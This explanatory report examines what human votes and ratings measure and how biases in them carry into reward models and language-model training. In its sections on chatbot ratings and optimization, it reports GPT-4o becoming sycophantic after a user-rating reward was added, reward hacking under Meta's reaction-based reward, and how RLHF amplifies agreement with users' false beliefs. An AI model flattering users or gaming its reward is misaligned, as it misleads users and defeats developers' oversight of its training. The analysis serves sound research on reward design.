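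Stated values and actual votes overlap. *The Language of Approval* (2025) compares earlier surveys of Reddit users and moderators with the features of posts that get positive feedback. In a survey of 212 users, about half of the values mentioned concerned the quality of content, while 46% of 115 moderators wanted to encourage considerate behavior. The paper found that readable, specific writing improved a post's chances of positive feedback, after adjusting for timing and the author's reputation. But readers can recognize clear writing more easily than factual errors. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) reports that some moderators don't consider upvotes a reliable sign of quality in communities that depend on expertise, such as r/AskHistorians.

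Votes can also reward or punish the author. Cheng and colleagues matched authors with similar records whose comments the text model rated nearly equal in quality but which had received very different votes. On CNN's site, after an author's comment was badly received, their later comments in the same thread got approval shares 48 percentage points lower than the text predicted. The researchers acknowledge that a better model of the text might reduce that gap. During the following week, downvotes also made up a larger share of the votes that the punished authors cast on other people's comments, so some of those downvotes may have had little to do with the comments themselves.

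### Who votes versus how they vote

Unrepresentative voters and votes cast for other reasons can produce exactly the same score. Suppose 1,000 people read a comment, and 600 like it while 400 dislike it. If everyone voted according to their opinion, it would score +200. Here are two ways it could end up at −30:

| | Likers who vote | Dislikers who vote | Upvotes | Downvotes | Net score | Score if everyone voted |
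|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikers vote more often | 30 of 600 | 60 of 400 | 30 | 60 | −30 | +200 |
| Some likers downvote to punish the author | 54 of 600 | 36 of 400 | 30 | 60 | −30 | −333 |

In the first row, every vote is sincere, but dislikers are three times as likely to vote as likers. Getting everyone to vote would fix that score. In the second row, both groups vote at the same rate, but 24 of the 54 likers who vote give the comment a downvote because they can't stand its author. Getting everyone to vote would make this score worse, because the same proportion of the remaining likers would downvote too.

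A developer who knew how often each group voted could correct the first row by counting each liker's vote 20 times and each disliker's about 7 times, but that might be a mistake. If the dislikers voted three times as often because they felt three times as strongly, total utility is negative and the original −30 has the right sign. Correcting the second row requires information about motives, which weights based on voting rates can't supply.

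Blind judgments change both who is judging and what influences them, so they don't separate the two problems. GuessTheKarma's players were different people from the original voters, and they had no scores to follow, no authors to punish and no ranking to correct. A researcher could separate the problems by asking a random sample of a forum's readers what they thought of a comment, then comparing each answer with how that reader had voted, if at all.

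## What models trained on votes have learned

A reward model gets only the text of a comment, so it can predict votes only to the extent that they depend on the wording. If votes were random, no model could predict them better than chance. Several models do much better than chance, either because they detect what readers like or because they detect the kinds of text that tend to get more readers.

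### Accuracy on unseen votes

Stanford released one early model of this kind, SteamSHP, in 2023. It was trained on the SHP pairs of Reddit comments, in which the later comment has the higher score, and on comparisons by hired annotators. Given a post and two replies, it predicts which reply people found more helpful. The larger of its two versions correctly predicted 72.8% of the labels that the developers had kept out of training as a test, compared with 50% for guessing.

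According to Stanford's documentation, accuracy for a model of this size ranges from about 65% to 80% depending on the subreddit. It is higher when one comment's score is many times the other's. Models transfer poorly between unrelated subreddits, for example from cooking to cars.

None of this shows how much of the 72.8% reflects preference, because the test labels contain the same biases as the training labels. In an earlier example, readers liked explanations twice as much as jokes, but jokes won two-thirds of the pairs because they got four times the exposure. Jokes would also win two-thirds of the held-out pairs, so a model that always picked the joke would be 67% accurate, while a model that had learned what readers like and always picked the explanation would be 33% accurate.

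The test pairs also follow SHP's time rule, so a model that learned to recognize late comments by their style would get credit for it. The better results on large score ratios don't prove that models learned preferences either, since differences in exposure can also widen the ratio.

The poor transfer suggests that the models learned something more local than general helpfulness. In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) collected answers and votes from many subreddits and trained a language model on the preferences, with the subreddit's name included in the input. Including the name substantially improved the model's performance, and replacing the names with random ones made performance much worse.

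Votes contain information about what particular communities reward, and a model that pools communities loses some of it. But giving a model the subreddit's name could also improve its predictions by indicating which kinds of comment get seen there. If early jokes crowd out all other comments in one forum but not in another, a model given the forum's name will predict votes better without having learned any more about what readers prefer.

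### Screening out cues

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a more thorough attempt to separate the two. Its dataset, CreativePreferences, has 317 million human judgments on 2.8 million texts, including jokes, short stories, news, academic papers, code and mathematical answers. Most of the judgments are totals rather than individually recorded decisions. Engagement with news organizations' tweets accounts for about 219 million, and upvotes on jokes for 76 million.

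Three of the prediction tasks use votes on posts or answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange:

- For r/Jokes, the researchers compared the top quarter of jokes by score with the bottom quarter, among jokes of similar length, format and topic.
- For r/WritingPrompts, where people write stories in response to a prompt, they compared stories that scored at least 10 with lower-scoring ones of similar length.
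- For Math Stack Exchange, they compared answers that scored at least 3, and that the asker had accepted, with answers that scored 0 or less.

In the mathematics data, a model can often predict which of two answers scored higher without reading either one. Among 411,604 pairs of answers to the same question, the earlier answer had the higher score 67.3% of the time, but the longer answer only 52.9% of the time. In one early version of the dataset, the high-scoring and low-scoring answers belonged to different questions, so a simple model based on word frequencies could separate them fairly well from the question alone.

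The researchers measured this with AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-scoring text above a randomly chosen low-scoring one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The simple model had an AUC of 0.65 when given only the question and 0.68 when also given the answer. Most of its apparent ability to rank answers therefore came from predicting which questions attract votes. After the researchers balanced the two groups by year and by how well the question predicted the outcome, the AUC was 0.47 with the question alone and 0.59 with the full text.

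They screened for other misleading cues in three ways. First, they shuffled the words of each text. If a supposed measure of comic timing still separates good jokes from bad ones after shuffling, it must be measuring vocabulary or length. Second, they compared only texts that shared a suspected cue, such as texts from the same period, and checked whether the measure still predicted votes. Third, they had a language model judge whether each measure concerned the quality of the work or its circumstances.

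As a check, the researchers added a footnote mark to 55% of high-scoring jokes and 15% of low-scoring ones. The screening detected the mark, even when they disguised the measure that picked it up as a point about the joke's ending. But the procedure can miss problems. In the story data, many low-scoring "stories" were automatic notices that moderators had removed a post, which an earlier round of balancing and deduplication had missed.

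After identifying a cue, the researchers deleted it from the texts, compared texts that shared it, or subtracted the part of the model's prediction that the cue could explain. The next table shows the effect of subtraction. The written criteria are descriptions of quality that a language model applies to each text, such as "misdirection and reveal design" for jokes. The full model learns directly from the texts and their votes.

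| Votes on | AUC of written criteria | AUC of full model | AUC of full model after subtracting cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Stories | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Math Stack Exchange answers | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

All three corrected figures are above chance, so the full models learned something besides the cues on the list. The corrected model still does better than the written criteria on stories, but it does worse on jokes and mathematics, so for those two there is no clear evidence that training on votes taught it anything about quality that the criteria don't cover.

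The correction is deliberately harsh, because it also removes any real quality that correlates with a cue. The list for jokes includes signs that a joke has already circulated, and readers may well prefer jokes they haven't heard. The list for stories includes short paragraphs, which some people find easier to read. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that no statistic can show whether such a feature is part of the preference they want to measure.

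The researchers also had no count of how many people saw each joke or story, so they could adjust only for the signs of exposure they could identify. A separate test of timing and exposure showed no difference for jokes and mixed results for stories. The full model's advantage over the criteria fell from 0.097 to 0.037 in one analysis, and by about 30% in another that compared items within the same fifth of the data.

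The researchers also retrained the joke model on jokes up to 2018 and tested it on jokes from 2019 and 2020. Its AUC was 0.042 lower than that of the model trained on all years, and its advantage over the written criteria fell from 0.060 to 0.007, while the criteria worked about as well as before. Part of the loss may come from having less training data, but much of what the model learned beyond the criteria seems to have been specific to a period, perhaps because tastes changed or because different jokes were going around. A developer who trained on old votes wouldn't detect this loss by testing on a random sample of the same votes.

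### Preferences that are hard to put into words

The gap between the written criteria and the full model is the part of the predictable preference that the researchers couldn't write down as criteria. For stories, the criteria achieve 57% of the full model's improvement over chance, calculated as (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5). For jokes, a larger set of criteria achieves about 85%. The researchers were surprised, because they had expected humor to be among the hardest things to explain.

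Across 28 tasks, community votes were the hardest shared preference to put into words, and experts' selections, such as prizes, were the easiest. The median gap in AUC was 0.047 for community votes, 0.044 for decisions by gatekeepers, such as accepting a paper, and 0.022 for experts' selections. Votes were therefore only slightly harder to put into words than gatekeepers' decisions. The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgment.

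Spangher and colleagues connect this gap to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which members of a group pick up by taking part but can't fully state. They say they haven't shown that the gap is knowledge of this kind. Popularity could produce the same pattern. A prize jury usually considers every entry on its list, whereas votes from thousands of people also depend on how many people saw each text and on herding, where voters follow earlier votes. A model trained on those votes can learn which texts benefited from these effects, which a description of good writing can't capture.

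The researchers did rule out some versions of this explanation. Popular texts get copied around the web, so a language model might have memorized them. But on the five tasks where the researchers could check, the gap was no larger for texts that could have been in the model's original training data than for later ones.

Much of what the criteria miss in stories can be described. The researchers had a language model write a 60-word description of each story without knowing its score, then trained another model on the descriptions alone. It reached an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.80 for one trained on the full stories and 0.67 for the written criteria. In a manual sample, descriptions of upvoted stories mentioned a comic twist or a subversion of expectations 41% of the time, compared with 31% for the rest. Turning such features into general rules for judging a story seems hard, since a twist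 can be delightful in one story and tiresome in another.

Rules of that kind matter because developers increasingly train models against written criteria instead of votes or comparisons. When the criteria and the full model selected different stories for the same prompt, the community's favorite was the full model's choice about 1.5 times as often as it was the criteria's. Votes therefore seem to contain information about stories that the criteria don't capture, although some of it may concern which stories people noticed.

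### Emotion in the votes, reasoning in the models

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied what distinguishes answers with many votes and whether language models have learned these differences. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Reddit, the question-and-answer site Quora, and its Chinese counterpart, Zhihu. They ranked each answer only against other answers to the same question and divided the ranks into four levels of engagement.

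A language model then scored answers on three dimensions: logic (explicit claims and support for them), affect (emotional appeal) and expression (striking or memorable phrasing). On a sample of 100 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of human raters. Votes were positively associated with affect and expression, but had a weak negative association with logic.

The researchers also asked four language models to write answers aimed at each of the four levels. For higher levels, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. A predictor trained on these artificial answers identified the target level of other artificial answers almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but it was useless for predicting engagement with real answers, where the correlation was −0.07. A predictor trained on real answers transferred much better, with a correlation of 0.76 on artificial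 ones.

Developers had not trained these models on the votes, so the study shows what the models already associate with engagement, not what they would learn from it. Three of the four models also did worse than a simple text-based predictor when prompted to rank real answers directly. A developer who replaced votes with a language model's guesses about them would therefore get quite different labels.

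It is less clear that readers dislike explicit reasoning. Answers to the same question still differ in when they were posted and where they appear on the page, which could affect their scores. An emotional opening might also keep people reading long enough to vote, while fewer people may finish a carefully argued answer.

The researchers' own survey gives another reason for doubt. They showed 100 people pairs of answers, one real and one artificial, and asked which they would rather like or endorse. People chose the artificial answers, with their explicit reasoning, 60% of the time, although they nearly always judged the real one more likely to be human. They chose an edited version with less explanation 67% of the time, but the margins of error overlap. The survey doesn't test the votes directly, because it didn't compare popular answers with unpopular ones. Still, the extra reasoning evidently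 didn't put people off much when they could see both answers.

### A search tool that quotes popular comments

Reddit's search tool, Reddit Answers, now answers questions by finding relevant threads and combining selected comments into one written response. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited the tool in *The Wisdom of the Loudest* with 10,000 questions, each based on a real post from one of 20 advice and support communities. They asked every question three times and compared the comments the tool used with the others in the same threads, 14.68 million in all.

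A comment's score relative to others in its thread best predicted whether the tool selected it. The typical selected comment had a higher score than 91% of its thread, compared with 45% for the typical comment it passed over. Selected comments appeared a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the others. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of the total but 0.53% of those selected.

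Outsiders can't see how the tool selects posts. It may use scores directly, or it may select relevant answers that voters also happened to like. The posts the questions were based on provide a partial test, because each is known to be relevant to its question. The tool retrieved the original post for only 36% of questions from large communities and 43% from small ones. A post with about 2.7 times the score had 24% higher odds of being retrieved in large communities and 16% higher odds in small ones. Relevance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, although high-scoring posts may also be clearer or have more discussion.

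If people follow the tool's quotations back to Reddit and vote there, comments that already had high scores will score even higher. This would extend position bias beyond the thread. Future vote data would then partly reflect the tool's selections, and researchers couldn't correct for them if they knew only where each comment had appeared in its thread.

The tool and the voters both favored formal language and disfavored personal experience, but they differed on toxic comments. Voters were slightly more likely to reward them, while the tool was slightly less likely to select them when their visibility was the same. The tool was less likely to select comments about personal experience even after accounting for score and position, and it then rewrote much of what remained. First-person singular words made up 3.3% of the comments it quoted but 0.06% of its own responses.

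In these communities, voters also disfavored positive emotion, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that higher votes were associated with emotional appeal. The two studies measured emotion differently, and one covered advice forums on subjects such as tax and medical symptoms while the other covered a general question-and-answer site. A model trained on votes from one kind of site would learn some preferences that don't apply to the other, much as SteamSHP's developers found with cooking and cars.

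### Training on private reactions

AI companies collect their own kind of vote from chatbot users, who can often rate a response with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or an emoji. Users don't see how other people rated the response, so these ratings are free of herding. Each response usually has one reader, which removes most differences in exposure. But users still choose whether to rate, so self-selection remains.

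In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It wrote that user ratings can favor more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift.

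Besides the ratings, the update included new ways of using the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of each change, so its explanation rests on the judgment of people who knew the system well.

OpenAI's checks before the release had the same weakness as tests on held-out votes. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new model, but a trial that measures approval can't reveal that a model has become sycophantic. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy.

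*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained on a positive reaction alone. It predicts the chance that a user will give a response a "love" reaction. Meta combined this reward with separate ones for helpfulness and safety. In a live trial, the resulting model received 28% more love reactions. The researchers also report reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to raise its reward that its developers didn't intend, and say that the goals need careful balancing.

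The predicted chance of a love reaction is like upvotes per view on a site without downvotes. It corrects for how many people saw a response, but it depends on both how many of them liked it and how readily they react. Suppose 1,000 people receive a warm reply, another 1,000 receive a plain one, and 700 people in each group are satisfied. If 6% of the satisfied people react to the warm reply and 2% to the plain one, the warm reply gets 42 reactions and the plain one gets 14. Training on these reactions would make the model warmer, even though both replies satisfied the same number of people.

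That might still be right if people react more often because they care more, as in the earlier derivation based on the effort of voting, but not if they do so because an emoji seems like a natural reply to a friendly message. Sycophancy is another problem, and getting everyone to rate every response wouldn't fix it, because people who hold a mistaken belief can't easily tell that a response confirming it deserves a thumbs-down.

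### When optimization amplifies a bias

Training a language model against a biased reward doesn't always make the bias worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. The original model assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. In the ideal case described earlier, optimization multiplies each probability by e^(β × reward) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The strength of the optimization, β, is 1 divided by the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

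Let p be the fraction of the original model's responses that show some behavior, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. Let M₁ be the average of e^(β × reward) among those responses, M₀ the average among the others, and Z the average over all of them. Then:

change in the fraction = p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

The behavior becomes more common exactly when M₁ is greater than M₀. If the original model never agrees with false beliefs, p is zero and this kind of optimization can't introduce the behavior. The effect also disappears if the model always agrees.

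When optimization is weak, a behavior spreads if responses that show it have a higher average reward than those that don't. Adding a reward based on thumbs ratings could therefore change which behavior spreads. Suppose the main reward is on average 0.3 higher for responses that correct a mistake, while the thumbs reward is 0.2 higher for responses that agree with it. If the developer adds the two with equal weight, correction has the higher total by 0.1. If the developer doubles the weight on thumbs without changing either reward model, agreement has the higher total by 0.1.

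Averages can mislead when optimization is strong. Suppose 80% of responses correct the user, and each has a reward of 1. The other 20% agree with the user. One in ten of these is charming enough to have a reward of 5, and the rest have a reward of 0, so agreement has the lower average reward, 0.5. The table shows what happens as optimization increases, including under best-of-N, in which the model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward.

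| Optimization | Responses that agree with the user |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| β = 0.1 | 19% |
| β = 1 | 59% |
| Best of 2 | 7% |
| Best of 10 | 18% |
| Best of 100 | 87% |

Slight optimization for the reward reduces agreement, as the averages suggest, but heavy optimization makes the few charming, sycophantic responses dominant. A developer who tested only the best-of-2 system would conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy and would badly misjudge the best-of-100 system.

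Shapira and colleagues trace the bias in the reward to the comparisons people made, since a reward model learns to favor agreement if the people who compare responses favor it. In their account, optimization amplifies this bias but doesn't create it. Differences in reward that favored agreement were common in their experiments and shifted the model's behavior in every setup they considered.

The formula applies to any behavior, including biases that come from votes. Besides the early jokes in the previous example, these could be formal language, emotional openings or anything else that correlated with high scores for reasons other than readers' preferences.

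Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with the user's stated view. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from increasing, which keeps the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce. To apply the penalty, a developer must recognize the unwanted behavior in a response. This is feasible for agreement with a claim but much harder for exposure bias, because a joke people upvoted for being funny may look just like one they upvoted because it was at the top of the page.

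## Voting systems that separate visibility, agreement and intensity

The Wilson bound and Counterfactual Voting Adjustment are meant to correct votes already cast. Some sites instead change what voters see, what a vote can express, or how votes are added up.

### Showing both answers to every voter

Arena, a public website long known as Chatbot Arena, ranks language models by blind pairwise votes. A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can vote for either answer, call it a tie, or say that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a score for each language model.

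The two texts in a pair get equal exposure, and there is no earlier score to follow. Voters could still favor the left or right side, so the *SlopBench* (2026) arena, where people pick the sloppier of two texts, randomizes the sides. Voters also may not read what they see. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a similar site that counted a vote only if the person had time to read both answers. After this and other checks, 1,291 of 1,685 votes remained. Visitors can also leave without voting, so the vote rate isn't 100%, unlike with hired annotators.

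The "both are bad" button records an absolute judgment, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that such judgments change over time. They analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Individual voters became harsher, and people who arrived in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than those who arrived in 2023. Chen and colleagues think better models raised people's standards.

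An upvote is also an absolute judgment, since the reader compares one answer with a standard in their head. Readers may hold two answers in the same thread, one from 2022 and one from 2024, to different standards even if equally many people see them. A reader who chooses between the two applies the same standard to both.

Equal exposure doesn't make voters good judges of accuracy. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, tested reward models on 16,038 pairs from Arena, labeled by 6,120 people. On hard prompts, the best reward model matched the voters' choices 66.6% of the time, and a crude "verbosity" baseline matched them 59.8% of the time. But the baseline averaged only 46% on questions with checkable answers. Longer answers may be more useful, or voters may take length as a sign of effort. Either way, a reward model trained on these votes could learn to favor length,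 a bias that exposure can't explain.

Most criticism of Arena concerns its leaderboard. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) summarizes a 2025 finding by Singh and colleagues that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Suppose ten versions are equally good and chance typically moves each measured score by 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average, unless the site scores that version again with new votes. Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed proprietary models more often than open ones, which gave their developers more data for tuning models to Arena's voters.

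*The Trust Paradox* (2026) describes a prominent case in which the experimental version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in a leaderboard differed substantially from the model it released. Even so, all eight researchers in the study preferred leaderboards based on human votes to fixed benchmarks.

The top of the leaderboard can also depend on very few votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched 57,477 Arena votes for the most influential ones. Reversing three of them, or deleting five, changed which model came first. This mainly shows that the leading models were nearly tied. Changing votes at random barely affected the overall order, and three votes wouldn't noticeably change a reward model trained on all 57,477 pairs. Entrants who tune their models to voters' habits are a bigger problem for training,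 because their answers are part of the data.

### Randomizing the page

A forum can randomize the order of answers more easily than it can make readers compare them in pairs. For example, a site could shuffle the answers and hide their scores in 5% of visits to a thread, then rank the answers using only the votes from those visits. Each answer gets the same exposure on average, so the vote totals estimate the equal-exposure score without a model of position bias, though they still depend on the vote rate.

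The experiment's scores are imprecise because it includes only a small share of visits. If a thread gets 20,000 visits, 1,000 of them are in the experiment. An answer with 30 upvotes and 10 downvotes in those visits scores +20, with a typical random error of about 6. The site could distinguish it from an answer at 0, but probably not from one at +12. Few threads get even that many visits. The experiment also makes some readers scroll past bad answers that the ordinary ranking would have pushed down.

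### Voting twice on the same comment

Even with equal exposure, an upvote can mean "more people should see this" or "I agree". On LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI, readers can use a karma vote to approve or disapprove of a comment as a contribution, and a separate agreement vote to agree or disagree with its claims. Agreement votes don't affect the author's karma. The Effective Altruism Forum later adopted the same system for comments.

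Separate karma and agreement votes would help with the problem on r/unpopularopinion, where some members follow the voting rule and others vote by their own opinion. A well-argued comment that most readers disagree with could have a karma score of +40 and an agreement score of −25.

Users' reactions to the new votes were mixed. One wrote that their old votes had roughly reflected how glad they were that someone had written a comment, multiplied by how much they agreed with it. They thought this product was a better guide to what others should read. Another could not interpret a comment at +8 for karma and −9 for agreement without knowing how many people had cast each kind of vote. Several expected karma to follow agreement in most cases. If they were right, the second vote adds information mainly on contentious comments, where a single score is most ambiguous.

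Neither score corrects for exposure, since more readers can cast more votes of both kinds. A reward model also needs a single ranking, so a developer has to decide how much agreement matters. Suppose comment P has a karma score of 30 and an agreement score of −10, while Q has 20 and +15. If the developer multiplies the agreement score by a weight and adds it to the karma score, P ranks first for any weight below 0.4 and Q for any weight above it. The choice of weight depends on whether the developer wants a model that contributes to discussions or one that people believe, so the votes can't determine it.

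### Finding support across opposed groups

Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, separates two kinds of agreement with only one vote. Users write notes to correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. As Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) explain in *Two Fault Lines*, the system works out who disagrees with whom from the ratings alone, using this model:

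predicted rating = constant + rater effect + note effect + rater factor × note factor

The constant is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and the rater effect is how lenient one person is. The factors are positions on a line. People who rate the same notes alike get similar factors, and in practice the line mostly runs from the political left to the right. The product of the rater's and the note's factors is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The note effect is the support that remains after the model accounts for leniency and viewpoint.

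Fitting the model means choosing the values that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each effect and 0.03 times the square of each factor. A note qualifies for publication if its note effect is at least 0.40, a threshold that appears in both the original paper, *Birdwatch* (2022), and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

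The unequal penalties matter most when only one side has rated a note. Suppose the constant is 0.3, every rater effect is 0, and the rater factor is +1 for everyone on the left and −1 for everyone on the right. If 90 people on the left rate a note and all find it helpful, their ratings are 0.7 above the constant. The note effect and the note factor must therefore add up to about 0.7, but any split would fit the ratings equally well. The penalty is lowest when the factor is five times the effect, so the model assigns 0.58 to the factor, which represents viewpoint, and only 0.12 to the note effect.

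Now compare two notes that both sides have rated:

| Note | Left raters who found it helpful | Right raters who found it helpful | Supporters | Net score | Approval share | Note factor | Note effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90 | +80 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Y | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 48 | +36 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

Note X has an average rating of 1 on the left and 0 on the right. Fitting these averages requires 0.3 + effect + factor = 1 and 0.3 + effect − factor = 0, so the effect is 0.2 and the factor is 0.5. Note Y averages 0.8 on both sides, so its factor is 0 and its effect is 0.5. The penalties change these figures by about 0.001. Only Y passes the threshold, although X has nearly twice as many supporters and a higher approval share.

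In this example, the constant plus the note effect is the average of the two sides' approval rates, regardless of how many raters each side has. Another 900 approving raters on the left would raise X's net score to +980 but leave its note effect at 0.2. A note that one side loves and the other rejects gets the same note effect as a note that half of each side likes, because both average 50%. The live system has a separate rule for divisive notes, which requires the note factor to be between −0.5 and 0.5.

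### How well Community Notes works

X publishes the scoring code and the ratings, so outsiders can check the system. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced 99.7% of the note statuses on the live site. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, the current version supplements the equation with additional models for particular topics and groups, minimum levels of support, and filters on raters. Each model still places people on a single line.

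Researchers tested whether one dimension is enough by fitting the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and then adding a second factor. In a check on a later release of the data, the second factor reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by about a quarter as much as the first had. The researchers interpret this factor as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news organizations. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those with the least disagreement on the second factor and 11.7% of those with the most.

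X may have been right to leave those notes unpublished. Their note effects were low even when the model had two factors, and some may have been less helpful. But anyone designing a system that rewards agreement between opponents has to decide which opponents count. Requiring agreement across both lines of disagreement would publish fewer notes than accepting agreement across either one.

Exposure matters less than for a net score, because the model doesn't count a missing rating as zero. It still matters, since a note that few people rate may never collect support from both sides. X published 7.76% of Greek-language notes and 10.85% of all notes. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%.

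Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that careful and careless raters have equal influence once the model has accounted for viewpoint. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) reports that when a claim was harder to check, raters were more likely to mark a note as missing key points but no more likely to mark it as incorrect. Raters with opposing views may therefore agree more easily on claims that are easy to check. Andreou and Sirivianos also cite a simulation by Truong and colleagues in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared.

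### Acceptable to both sides or preferred on average

A developer might object that the note effect measures what opposed groups can accept, not what people prefer on average. In a forum where 90% of readers are on the left, note X pleases 90% of all readers and note Y pleases 80%. Choosing Y gives a small minority as much weight as the majority.

On the other hand, X's raters may have been mostly on the left only because of who happened to see it. If readers as a whole are evenly split, X pleases 50% of them and Y pleases 80%. X is the better choice on average only if more than 80% of readers are on the left, and the ratings on one note can't show whether they are. Averaging the two sides equally keeps the result from depending on who happened to see the note, but it can give the wrong answer when one side really is much larger. A developer who knew the true proportions could estimate average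 preference by weighting the sides accordingly.

Broad acceptance of a fact-check is also desirable in itself, because a correction does little good if the people it concerns dismiss it. This reason is weaker for a short story, which can be worth writing even if half of all readers dislike it.

The note effect is one number per note, so a reward model could learn it. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes training a reward model to predict how different types of users would rate a note, calculating the note effect from those predictions, and using it as the reward. According to CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), Axios reported that X was also testing a way to highlight ordinary posts that are popular among people who normally disagree.

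### Votes of different sizes

None of these systems records intensity well. LessWrong lets users click and hold to cast a strong vote, which counts for more than a normal one. How much more depends on the voter's karma, according to a guide by jimrandomh and others:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

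A score of +16 could come from one delighted veteran or from 16 mildly pleased newcomers. Newcomers can't express strong feeling, because their normal and strong votes both count for 1. The argument for weighting votes by karma is that people with more karma tend to have better judgment. If so, the weighting improves the score as a measure of quality, but it makes the score harder to read as a measure of how strongly people feel.

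Users also give up nothing by casting a strong vote. A commenter in *Vote power should scale with karma*, a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that a user with 100 karma could have more influence than the commenter, whose strong vote was worth 9 points, by casting strong votes much more often. The difference between a normal and a strong vote therefore partly reflects each voter's habits.

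Quadratic voting makes people pay for strength. Each person can buy any number of votes for or against something, and the price is the square of the number: 1 credit for one vote, 4 for two, 9 for three. Let u be how many credits a change in the outcome is worth to a person, and p the chance that one more vote brings about that change. Buying v votes produces an expected net gain of:

p × u × v − v²

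The gain is highest when the next vote costs as much as it is worth. An additional vote is worth p × u and costs about 2v, so:

v = p × u / 2

If p is the same for everyone, a person who cares four times as much buys four times as many votes, and the vote total is proportional to the sum of everyone's utilities. Take the earlier example of 80 people with a utility of 1 and 20 with a utility of −6. If a utility of 1 leads someone to buy one vote, the vote total is −40, the same as the total utility.

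Under other pricing rules, the number of votes people buy isn't proportional to how much they care. If every vote costs the same, people for whom a vote is worth more than the price buy as many as they can, and everyone else buys none. If the price is the cube of the number of votes, someone who cares four times as much buys only twice as many. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, state more generally that only a quadratic price makes the cost of an additional vote proportional to the number of votes already bought.

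The derivation requires everyone to face the same p. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014), Lalley and Weyl showed that p differs between voters when people vote strategically, but proved that the loss in total utility still becomes negligible as the number of voters grows. However, their result concerns a single decision between two options, and forum readers rarely think about their chance of changing a ranking.

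Credits must also be worth the same to everyone. If people pay with money, a rich person buys more votes than a poor person who cares equally. A site could give everyone the same number of free credits, but then a person's votes show only how much they care about each answer relative to the others. With 100 credits, someone who cares about one answer can give it 10 votes, and someone who cares equally about four can give each of them 5. A third person who feels twice as strongly about the same four answers can also give each only 5.

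Finally, each person must have only one account, because splitting ten votes evenly between two accounts reduces their total cost from 100 credits to 50. Quadratic voting also doesn't correct for differences in exposure, because people buy votes only on answers they have seen.

### Removing the downvote

Some platforms have simplified voting by removing downvotes. Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Fewer Reviews but Better Content*, studied a restaurant review platform that did so. They looked for a sudden change in reviews at the date of removal, so their results could include the effects of anything else that happened at the same time. People wrote fewer reviews afterwards, but the reviews were better.

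The fall in quantity was larger among long-standing reviewers, possibly because they considered the change unfair. The improvement was concentrated among reviewers with few followers, and the researchers suggest that the people who kept writing wanted to stand out. By contrast, *Haters Gonna Hate?* (Khern-am-nuai, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) reports that the number of posts and replies rose on a discussion forum that removed downvotes. The replies didn't become more negative, so people apparently didn't replace downvotes with hostile comments.

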